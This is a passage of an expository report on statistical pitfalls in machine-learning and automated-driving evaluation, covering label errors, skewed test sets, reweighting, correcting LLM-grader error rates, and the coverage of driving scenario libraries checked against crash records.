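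*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet's usual test set at least 6% were. These are minimums because people checked only labels that a model had contradicted. Volkov and colleagues found a higher figure, about 12%, partly because they checked every image, though they may also have applied a different standard.

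Simpler comparisons of predictions and labels also find labelling errors. Fergus's classifier predicted an animal in 848 of the 2,857 MammalWeb photographs labelled as empty. He inspected a random 48 of these and found an animal in at least five, so some of the classifier's apparent false alarms were correct. At that rate, about 90 of the 848 would contain an animal, or 3% of all the photographs labelled as empty.

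None of these methods can find a mistake that labellers make consistently, such as leaving out scooter riders, because the detector learns the same mistake in every fold.

### Whether anyone can draw a representative sample

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that a representative set of images is probably impossible to build in many fields. Nobody can list all the images a camera might take, so they can't be sampled at random. Most collections are quota samples, in which curators decide how many images each class needs and then take whatever they can find. A collection gathered from the web can't include photographs that aren't online.

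Their calculation is another form of the covariance formula for selection. If curators choose n of N images, the error in measured accuracy is

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between an image being chosen and the model being right about it, and σ is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores in the population. If the van company's logs hold a million frames, the correlation behind its 7.5-point error is only about 0.006. Goldman and Tsotsos are right that a tiny correlation can do serious damage and that nobody can estimate it from the chosen images alone.

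They also calculate that, with a correlation of 0.1, a developer would have to test half the population to keep the expected error within five points. This is too pessimistic, because the correlation varies with the share of images chosen. By their own formula, it can't exceed about 0.03 when curators choose 1,000 images from a million. If day frames stay four times as likely to be chosen as night frames, the company's error is 7.5 points whether its logs hold a million frames or a billion. Developers can't bound the error from a curated set alone, but that error isn't necessarily large.

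A developer can also define a smaller population. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided its images change little from year to year. Homeyer and colleagues define the population by the product's intended use, so blurred slides don't belong in the test if a laboratory's quality checks reject them before they reach the software. They recommend collecting images after those checks, in several countries, under a plan written in advance. The van company's logs for one year are also a bounded population. A result from a random draw of those logs would apply to those vans in that year, and splitting the logs by date would help show whether the result is likely to hold the next year.

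Sampling a bounded population answers the objection for ordinary accuracy figures, but not for very rare failures. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target of no more than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 random images, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it errs on fewer than one image in 100 million would take about 300 million images without a mistake. Goldman and Tsotsos instead recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions, but someone still has to choose the images for that examination. Among the 44 Alzheimer's studies, 18.2% used a method that highlights the parts of a scan behind a prediction, and Young and colleagues found that hardly any had checked those explanations against clinical evidence.

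## Correcting a score when the set is skewed or mislabelled

A tester who knows the target population's true proportions, or how often a curated set's labels are wrong, can use arithmetic to remove much of the error from a score without building a new set. The corrected score usually has a wider margin of error, and it depends on assumptions that the test data alone can't confirm.

### Reweighting the images

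Suppose a taxi company tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images, 700 from daytime and 300 from night. The detector is right on 95% of the day images and 75% of the night images, so it scores 89%. But the taxis mostly work late, and 60% of the images their cameras record in service are night images. With those shares, the score is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%

The company can make the same correction image by image, which is easier when there are many groups. Each image gets a weight equal to its group's share of the target population divided by its group's share of the set. A day image has a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and a night image 0.6/0.3, or 2. The corrected score is the total weight of the images the detector got right, divided by the total weight of all images.

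The 300 night images now supply 60% of the result, so luck in that small group matters more. Survey statisticians summarise the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 700 × 0.327 + 300 × 4, or about 1,429. The effective size is 1,000,000/1,429, or 700, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 points to 2.8. The formula assumes that scores vary equally in every group, but here they vary more at night. Calculating the error separately for each group gives a margin of 3.0 points, about the same as for 600 random images.

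The loss is much worse when a group is tiny. If only ten of the 1,000 images were taken at night, each would have a weight of 60, and the effective size would be about 28.

The weights are also only as accurate as the population figures. If the company knows only that night images make up between 50% and 70% of the total, the corrected score could be from 81% to 85%, before allowing for chance.

When no simple list of groups captures the difference between the set and the population, a classifier trained to tell curated images from random frames can supply the weights. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image a probability c of being a random frame, the image's weight is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and reflect what the images show, not their file format.

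### Gaps that weights cannot fill

If all 1,000 images were from daytime, the weight for night images would be 0.6 divided by zero, which is undefined. The company would know only that the detector is right on 95% of daytime images, which make up 40% of its work, so the overall accuracy could be anything from 38% to 98%. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one would give 95%, but this assumes that the detector works as well at night as by day.

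Smaller gaps in a test set also leave the overall score uncertain, but by less. Wet nights made up 15% of the van company's driving and none of its new test set, so even if the company knew its exact score in all other conditions, its overall score could lie anywhere within a 15-point range.

Weights also can't correct for selection within a group. Suppose the taxi company's staff chose well-lit night images, and the detector is right on only 65% of the night images it meets in service. Its true accuracy is then 77%. Reweighting cuts the error in the score from 12 points to six, but it makes the well-lit night images count for more. Reweighting removes the whole error only if, within each group, an image's chance of selection is unrelated to whether the detector gets it right. That is easier to believe when staff draw the images at random from each group. Testers of driverless cars do this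 when they oversample dangerous situations and weight them down afterwards.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Wrong labels need a different correction. Suppose a language model grades a chatbot's outputs as safe or unsafe. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe outputs that it passes. If θ is the true share of unsafe outputs, the share that the grader flags is

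p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% and flags 12% of outputs as unsafe, the implied true rate of unsafe outputs is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 82 are unsafe. The grader catches about 74 of them and also flags about 46 of the 918 safe ones, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms.

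Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. This grader switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of one-third, so its figures are too high for any chatbot that is usually safe. They also understate improvements. If a developer halved the true rate from 8.2% to 4.1%, the grader's figure would fall only from 12% to 8.5%.

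The same equation can correct an accuracy score when some yes-or-no labels are wrong. Suppose a detector's answers match 90% of the labels, and 5% of the labels are wrong. If the detector's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes, its true accuracy is (0.90 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or 94.4%. Without that assumption, the true accuracy could be from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if the detector repeats every labelling mistake. This is a real risk if the detector was trained on labels from the same people.

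### Uncertainty in the error rates

A tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of examples that both people and the grader have labelled. The estimates are uncertain, and the corrected rate inherits that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, n is the number of outputs in the test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe calibration examples.

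If the grader labels 10,000 outputs and the calibration set has 100 unsafe and 100 safe examples, the corrected rate is 8.2% plus or minus 4.7 points. A tester who treated the two error rates as exact would report a margin of about 0.7 points. Grading a million outputs would barely narrow the 4.7-point margin, because 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Most outputs are safe, so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected rate a lot.

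It therefore makes sense to spend more of the human effort on safe examples. A rule from Lee and colleagues would divide the same 200 examples into about 168 safe and 32 unsafe, reducing the margin to 3.8 points. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate. Without this adjustment, a grader that made no mistakes on 20 examples would appear to have an error rate of zero.

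Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test outputs, 200 calibration examples and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Intervals based on the grader's raw figure almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also performed well on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

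Using a grader may not be better than relying on human labels alone. In the example, the margin would also be about 3.8 points if people labelled 200 random outputs. Lee and colleagues tried seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, and none beat using the same number of human labels directly on the test. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did offer an advantage. A grader is more worthwhile if one calibration set can be used for many chatbots, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the grader's error rates to be the same for all of them.

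### When the correction breaks down

That requirement is hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To carry the uncertainty into the result, the researchers recalculated it 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for both error rates. This was sensible because three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates also applied to those pairs. Resampling cannot check this assumption, which they call plausible but untested.

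If the grader's specificity is 93% on a new chatbot's outputs instead of 95%, a measured rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 6.0%, not 8.2%. Errors in the human labels can also distort the correction. If the labellers make the same mistakes as the grader, both of its error rates will look lower than they are.

The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, the denominator is 0.15, so an error of one point in the flagged share moves the corrected rate by almost seven points. If they add up to exactly 1, the grader flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate, so the flagged share contains no information about θ.

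*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that graded AI agents handling transactions in conversation. The grader reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch, although it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a report without independent human data. This is right as long as the grader's sensitivity, the share of failed outputs it flags, is unknown. If human checks had established a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 1,000 independent outputs would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

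### A random audit with many machine labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The tester runs the grader on a large number of outputs, N, and has people label a smaller random sample of n others. The tester then runs the grader on the sample as well and subtracts its average error there from its overall figure:

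estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the grader's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), X̃ᵢ is an output that only the grader labelled, Xᵢ is an output in the audit, and Yᵢ is the human label for it. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

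Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. People audit 500 other outputs and find 45 unsafe. The grader flags 41 of these and 25 safe ones, 66 in all. That is 21 more than people found, or 4.2% of the audit, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe share in the large set is 12% − 4.2%, or 7.8%. The human labels alone give an estimate of 9.0%. The two estimates differ because the grader happened to flag a larger share of the audit (13.2%) than of the large set (12%).

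The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N), where σ²₁ is the variance of the grader's errors in the audit and σ²₂ is the variance of its labels in the large set. In the example this comes to 2.2 points, only slightly better than the 2.5 points from the human labels alone. A later refinement, PPI++, does better by adjusting how much the grader counts:

estimate = average human label + λ × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the audit)

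Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that with a well-chosen λ its variance is never larger than that of an estimate from human labels alone. In the example, the best value is about 0.58.

| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% margin |
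|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 outputs | 12.0% | 0.6 points |
| People alone, 500 outputs | 9.0% | 2.5 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 7.8% | 2.2 points |
| Both, λ = 0.58 | 8.3% | 1.8 points |

The last estimate is about as precise as 1,000 human labels would be. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency, which is true when λ is tuned. With λ fixed at 1, a grader that flagged outputs by coin toss would double the margin to about five points.

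Before an audit begins, testers can calculate how many labels they will need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software, and warns that planners who treat machine labels as human labels will choose too small a sample. To reduce the margin in the example to one point, a tester would need about 3,100 human labels without the grader, or about 1,500 with the grader and a very large number of machine labels.

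### Choosing outputs for the audit

The right correction depends on how the tester chose the outputs to audit. Prediction-powered inference suits a random audit, while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits a ready-made calibration set whose share of unsafe outputs differs from the test set's. If half the audited outputs were unsafe, the grader in the earlier example would flag 47.5% of them, 2.5 points too few. The original form of prediction-powered inference would then add 2.5 points to 12% and give 14.5%, although the true rate is 8.2%. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids it by using the grader's error rates on safe and unsafe outputs separately.

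The grader must also be developed without using the audited labels. If developers rewrite its instructions until it matches those labels, its error rate on the audited items will understate its error rate on the rest of the set, and the correction will be too small.

With only 200 human labels, a tester may get a better estimate by auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose people check 100 random outputs of each kind and find that 62 of the flagged ones and one of the unflagged ones are unsafe. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the large set gives an overall unsafe rate of 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 1%, or 8.3%. The margin of error is about two points, compared with 3.8 for 200 outputs chosen at random from the whole set, but the two-point figure is rough because it depends heavily on the single unsafe output found in the unflagged group.

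The same raw counts are unsuitable for the Rogan–Gladen formula. They would make the grader appear to have a sensitivity of 62/63 (98%) and a specificity of 99/137 (72%), which would give an impossible corrected rate of −22%.

These corrections don't change which requests the chatbot received. If the test has too few requests in Hindi, for example, the tester should correct the grader's errors within each language before reweighting the languages, because the grader may well make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

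### What the 2026 guidance recommends

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators who use automatically graded tests, covers some of this. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

The guide recommends diverse test items and a power analysis to decide how many to use. It also recommends keeping the items used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final score, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score as a starting point. This prevents evaluators from tuning prompts on the test items, but it widens the margin of error. If an evaluator reserves 250 of 1,000 items, the margin at 90% accuracy grows from 1.9 percentage points to 3.7. The guide gives no advice on reweighting a skewed set.

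It recommends comparing graders with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders, measuring agreement between them, and applying prediction-powered inference. It doesn't specify how large the human sample should be or give a formula for correcting the grader's error rates. To express uncertainty, it recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (their Bayesian counterpart).

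Anthropic had already recommended reporting a standard error with every score. The usual calculation accounts for chance in the choice of questions but assumes that the grader is always right, as Lee and colleagues observe of Miller's work on error bars. For the grader that flagged 12% of 10,000 outputs, this calculation would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, even though the 12% figure is nearly four points too high.

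The network's guide mainly covers what models can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as how to build a test set and interpret the results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), which makes recommendations on design, running and reporting, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The statistics are the same for both kinds of test, but false alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Grader errors can badly distort such a comparison, as the fall from 12% to 8.5% showed.

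Anthropic's guide *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks evaluators to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. A grader can be much better at spotting one than the other, so each needs its own error rates.

Evaluators could let readers work out the correction themselves by publishing the four counts from the audit and describing how they drew the sample. In the example, the counts are 41 unsafe outputs flagged, four unsafe outputs missed, 25 safe outputs flagged and 430 safe outputs passed.

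## Driving scenario libraries: estimating coverage and comparing them with road and crash records

Single images are not enough to test whether a driverless car brakes in time, because that depends on how everyone around it moves over several seconds. Developers store whole traffic situations in scenario libraries and replay them in simulation or on a test track. These libraries have the same selection problems as image sets, but testers can check them against long recordings of ordinary driving and reports of real crashes, outside sources that image sets rarely have.

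### How scenarios get into a library

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) distinguishes scenarios written by experts from those drawn from accident databases or recordings of everyday driving. Recordings show how often situations occur but contain few crashes. Crash reports contain no near misses, and experts can list only the scenarios they can imagine.

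Software can also generate scenarios. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model turns a written description, such as a car cutting in at a short gap, into a formal specification. A second program then alters a recorded scene as little as possible until it meets the specification. Separate checks accept the result only if the threat occurs and the tested car can still avoid a collision. For two kinds of threat, 71% of 400 attempts passed. This is a good way to fill a known gap, but someone must first describe the missing scenario.

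A library usually stores a scenario as a type with parameters. For a cut-in, these might be the speed of each car, the gap between them when one crosses into the other's lane, how hard that car then brakes, and how wet the road is. Dividing each of these five parameters into ten ranges gives 100,000 combinations, so a library can include every type on its list and still cover only a small fraction of the combinations within each type.

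Most organisations collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own format. The European project SUNRISE built a federation layer, software that lets a user search several databases from one place. Each database keeps its own format and needs only one interface to the layer. A second project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of coverage and representativeness, and tools that record each search so others can reconstruct it.

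Linking scenario databases should improve coverage, since a library from a snowy country may hold scenarios that others lack. But linking doesn't make the mix of scenarios match the roads where a car will drive. If one country contributes 50,000 scenarios and another 5,000, a random sample from the combined collection will come mostly from the first country, even if the car will drive in the second.

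The proportions matter because a scenario's risk depends on how often it occurs, how likely it is to end in a crash, and how bad the crash would be. Suppose the van company tests an automated driving system that meets an easy cut-in every 100 miles and crashes in one of every million cut-ins. It meets a wrong-way driver every 100,000 miles and crashes in one of every 100 such encounters. Wrong-way drivers are a thousand times rarer than easy cut-ins but cause ten times as many crashes.

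### The urn calculation

Testers can't list the scenario types they have never seen, but they can calculate how likely a random sample is to have missed a type of a given frequency. The calculation treats scenarios as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each type. If a type makes up a share p of all scenarios, n random draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing it at least once,

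n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

For a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, this gives 2,995 draws. Seeing every one of 20 such types takes about 6,000.

A scenario type that makes up about one in 1,000 scenarios is not especially rare on the road. If each scenario lasts 15 seconds, a driver meets that type about once every four hours. To be 95% sure of including at least one example of a type that occurs once in about 400 hours, a company would need roughly 300,000 random scenarios.

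The company can also use the sample to estimate roughly what share of future scenarios will belong to unseen types. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. If the company draws 3,000 scenarios and 12 types appear only once, about 0.4% of the scenarios its vans meet next will be of types it has not yet recorded.

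Both calculations require independent random draws, so scenarios from the same few drives provide less information than the same number drawn independently. Neither calculation works for scenarios that experts chose or software generated, because these are added to the library regardless of how often they occur.

### Letting software define the types

The urn calculation also needs a list of types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, let a neural network create the list from drone recordings of German motorways. Their completeness test has four steps:

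1. Compress each three-second scene, with the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, into a short list of numbers.
2. Assign the scene to the nearest of a fixed number of prototypes, each of which stands for a type.
3. Add an imaginary type with a chosen frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, and shrink the other types' shares to make room for it.
4. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this 100,000 times to find how many draws are enough in 95% of the runs.

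The table gives the minimum number of scenes a collection needs to count as complete for types that occur at or above the chosen frequency.

| Number of types | New type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the first column, doubling the number of types multiplies the required draws by almost eight, probably because the finer division leaves some types with only one or two scenes. The network sorted 9,841 training scenes, and a type with only one scene would need about 29,500 draws, close to the 29,986 in the table. In the last column, the imaginary type is the rarest, so the number of known types hardly affects how many draws are required.

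The result therefore depends heavily on the number of types, and Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable measure of the right number. The full collection of 14,058 scenes passes the 1-in-1,000 test with 64 types and fails it with 128. They also balanced the scenes so that about a third were lane changes to the left, a third were lane changes to the right, and the rest showed the car keeping its lane. Most cars on a real motorway keep their lane, so the shares in the calculation don't match frequencies on the road.

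A more basic limit of expert tags is that a scenario that fits none of them either gets the closest one or goes unlabelled, so a library can cover every tag while whole types of scenario are missing. Clustering can group scenes that nobody has named, but only using what was recorded. A mattress on the road, for example, would appear in the drone data as an odd swerve, if at all. The network also assigns every new scene to its nearest prototype, however poor the fit, so testers should look at the scenes farthest from their prototypes.

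### Measuring the distance between a library and the road

A library can cover every type and still have the wrong mix. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. For a single parameter it is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the share of library scenarios with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share on the road. With two samples of equal size, the tester can sort both, pair their values in order, and average the differences. Suppose four cut-ins in the library have gaps of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, and four from the road have gaps of 10, 16, 22 and 40 metres. The differences are 4, 8, 12 and 28 metres, so the distance is 13 metres.

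An engineer can more easily judge whether 13 metres matters than whether a distance between embeddings does. The Wasserstein distance also reflects how far apart the values are. If every gap were 20 metres in the library and 21 metres on the road, the Wasserstein distance would be only one metre, but the total variation distance, with gaps grouped into one-metre ranges, would be at its maximum.

The Fréchet distance is the special case of the Wasserstein distance for bell curves, which is why it was zero for the road and test images that differed only in the shape of their brightness distributions. The Wasserstein distance between those sets is about 16 brightness units, but it is just as insensitive to rare events. Replacing a 5-metre gap with a 40-metre one in one cut-in out of 1,000 changes the distance by only 3.5 centimetres.

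Zeng and colleagues used the measure to compare vehicles' acceleration in generated scenarios with logged driving from two public collections. As a baseline, two random halves of the logs differed by 0.15 metres per second squared in the first collection and 0.10 in the second. The threatening vehicles in the valid scenarios differed from the logs by 0.89 and 1.08. This larger difference is acceptable in scenarios meant to be dangerous, but it means a library should keep them separate from the part that is supposed to resemble ordinary driving.

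Comparing several parameters jointly can catch missing combinations, such as short gaps at high speed, but the tester then has to decide how many metres of difference in gap count as much as a difference of one metre per second in speed.

### When road data are thin

A company that has only just started driving in a city doesn't know the road side of the comparison very well. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, report an interval for the distance instead of one number. They sort driving conditions into categories, start with a guess about each category's share, and combine the guess with whatever road data exist:

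estimated share = (n₀ × guessed share + observed count) / (n₀ + n)

Here n is the number of road observations, and n₀ is the number of observations the guess counts as. Since nobody knows the right n₀, they report the distance for both the lowest and highest plausible values. They use total variation and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, not the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose weather records suggest that 15% of the vans' encounters in a new city will be on wet nights, but 10 of the first 40 were. If the 15% guess is given the weight of 5 observations, the estimated share is 23.9%, and if it is given the weight of 20, the share is 21.7%. This range greatly understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of weight. With 40 observations, chance alone gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way.

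Another problem with the published example is that it seems to compare the scenario library with an estimate made mostly from the library itself. It finds a total variation distance of between 0.1% and 0.5% between 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories and estimated road conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are highly representative, although they had deliberately included extra bad weather and night driving. The published distances for n₀ of 5, 10 and 20 are exactly what the formula gives if the road observations have the same proportions as the scenarios. In that case, the scenarios are about 37% away from the initial guess, and the formula multiplies this gap by n₀/(n₀ + 1,600). The method could still be useful with separate road data, and its designers plan to deal with cases where the scenarios and road data come from the same source.

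### 118 test cases from 33 million miles

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Qian, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Virginia Tech, started from a much larger set of road data. They used SHRP 2, a study that recorded about 33 million miles of driving by volunteers at six sites in the United States.

The researchers drew about 300,000 random 15-second segments, covering roughly 31,000 miles, with more segments from people who drove more. A random sample of that size would probably contain no serious crash, so they added the crashes separately. After removing segments that lacked radar data, were too slow or had no other vehicle within 60 metres, they were left with 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes. They described each one using 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

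A neural network first picked 118 cases that were as different from one another as possible, which improves coverage. The researchers then restored representativeness by weighting the cases so that together they matched the whole pool. Of the 118, 77 were more unusual than 99% of the pool, and the set included the six most extreme cases. A plain random sample of 118 matched the pool more closely on all three of the paper's measures of representativeness, but its cases were much more alike.

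To score an automated system, a tester would add up the weights of the cases in which it crashes, divide by the weighted distance driven, and correct for the extra crashes in the pool. Dividing the result by the human crash rate gives the system's risk relative to human drivers. The researchers checked this method by scoring the recorded drivers, who should get exactly 1. The drivers scored 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 3.14.

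This comparison, which Qian and colleagues treat as statistical validation, is a weak test because the cases and the human crash rate came from the same recordings. Agreement between them shows mainly that the weighting works as intended. The interval also means the set measures a crash rate only to within a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The weights are so uneven that, judging by the published intervals, the 118 cases hold about as much information as a dozen equally weighted ones.

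The researchers calculated scores for two hypothetical systems that each fail five of the 118 cases; no real automated system has taken the test in this study. One system scored 0.0001, far safer than people, because its failures were in rare situations with tiny weights. The other failed in ordinary traffic and scored 13.9. A developer who reported only "113 of 118 passed" would hide that difference.

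The pool has gaps that the weights can't fill. The team left out single-vehicle crashes, partly because they have no surrounding vehicles for the radar to measure. Another reason was that such crashes mostly result from human errors that automated systems are expected to avoid, but a safety test ought to check that expectation. The 48 numbers also don't include the weather, the light or whether a pedestrian is present.

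The drivers were a selected sample too. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) explains that SHRP 2's organisers began by calling people at random from a list of volunteers, then turned to open recruitment when few agreed. They also recruited extra drivers from the youngest and oldest age groups. The study therefore goes too far in calling the data an unbiased benchmark for human driving.

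*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports about 2,000 verified crashes in SHRP 2, ranging from major to minor. Including the minor crashes would narrow the interval, but the estimate would then cover less serious harm.

### From a count of crash types to a share of crashes

Crash records can also show what share of crashes a library covers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lists 37 pre-crash types, which describe what was happening just before a collision, and gives each type's share of crashes. Zeng and colleagues used the list to assess their scenario generator.

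| Pre-crash types | Number | Share of the 37 types | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve another road user and suit the method | 23 | 62% | 71.3% |
| Can be built from the public maps and recordings | 16 | 43% | 57.8% |
| Produced at least one valid scenario | 11 | 30% | 46.9% |

The project covers 16 of the 37 crash types, and those 16 account for 57.8% of crashes because they include many of the common ones. The crash shares came from outside the project, so its developers couldn't improve the result by dividing an easy type into several smaller ones.

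A type counts in the last row if it has one valid scenario, even if the generator fails on most versions of it. The 46.9% also doesn't mean that a car that passes the tests would avoid that share of crashes.

The frequency of a crash type also does not measure its severity. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that, among crashes in which a car or other light vehicle made the critical move, about 34% were rear-end conflicts and only about 2% were opposite-direction conflicts. But 3.23% of the opposite-direction crashes were fatal. If one crash in 200 were fatal overall, opposite-direction crashes would account for about 13% of the fatal ones. A developer should therefore report the share of deaths or serious injuries that a library's scenarios account for, as well as the share of crashes.

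### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used individual crashes rather than crash types. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 crashes with usable records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo then excluded cases that didn't suit its vehicle, its maps or its limit of 45 miles per hour, which left 72.

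In an earlier study, Waymo had replaced one of the drivers in each simulated crash with its software. When the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, no collisions occurred. A car that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit will not start most of these crashes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. When the software replaced the responder, who had to react to the initiator's move, it avoided 82% of the collisions.

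The 2022 study looked more closely at 16 simulations in which the responder had to brake or swerve hard. It compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model approached each conflict at the speed the software had chosen, so the comparison measured only the emergency reaction. The software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and the model avoided 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with the software and by 84% with the model.

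The choice of crashes is a strength, since Waymo started with every fatal crash in one place over ten years and published its reasons for excluding some. The outcomes are less independent, because Waymo built the simulator, the driving software and the model driver. The software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes, only two more than the model driver, and that result is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 50% to 90%. Crashes between human drivers also can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

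Crashes on public roads are the obvious check. Scanlon and colleagues cite Waymo's record for 2019, when its cars drove 6.1 million miles and had 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 real and 29 simulated. All had a low risk of injury. This record is consistent with the results from the reconstructed crashes, but it covers too few miles to test them well. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.06 deaths over that distance. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better.

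Analysts can test the simulations against road records sooner if they sort crashes by type. The simulations predict the largest reduction in crashes that the car would have started, a smaller one in crashes that others start, and none in crashes where someone hits a stationary car from behind. If a fleet's injury crashes fell by the same proportion in all three groups, the simulations would be leaving something out, even if the overall reduction looked good.

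The human crashes in such a comparison must come from roads and hours similar to those the automated vehicles drive. Feng Guo, who helped design the 118-case test, warns in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* that companies choose safer environments for their first deployments. Comparing such a fleet with the national crash rate would make it look safer than it is, just as the surplus of daytime images made the van company's detector look better than it was.

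### How engineers decide when to stop

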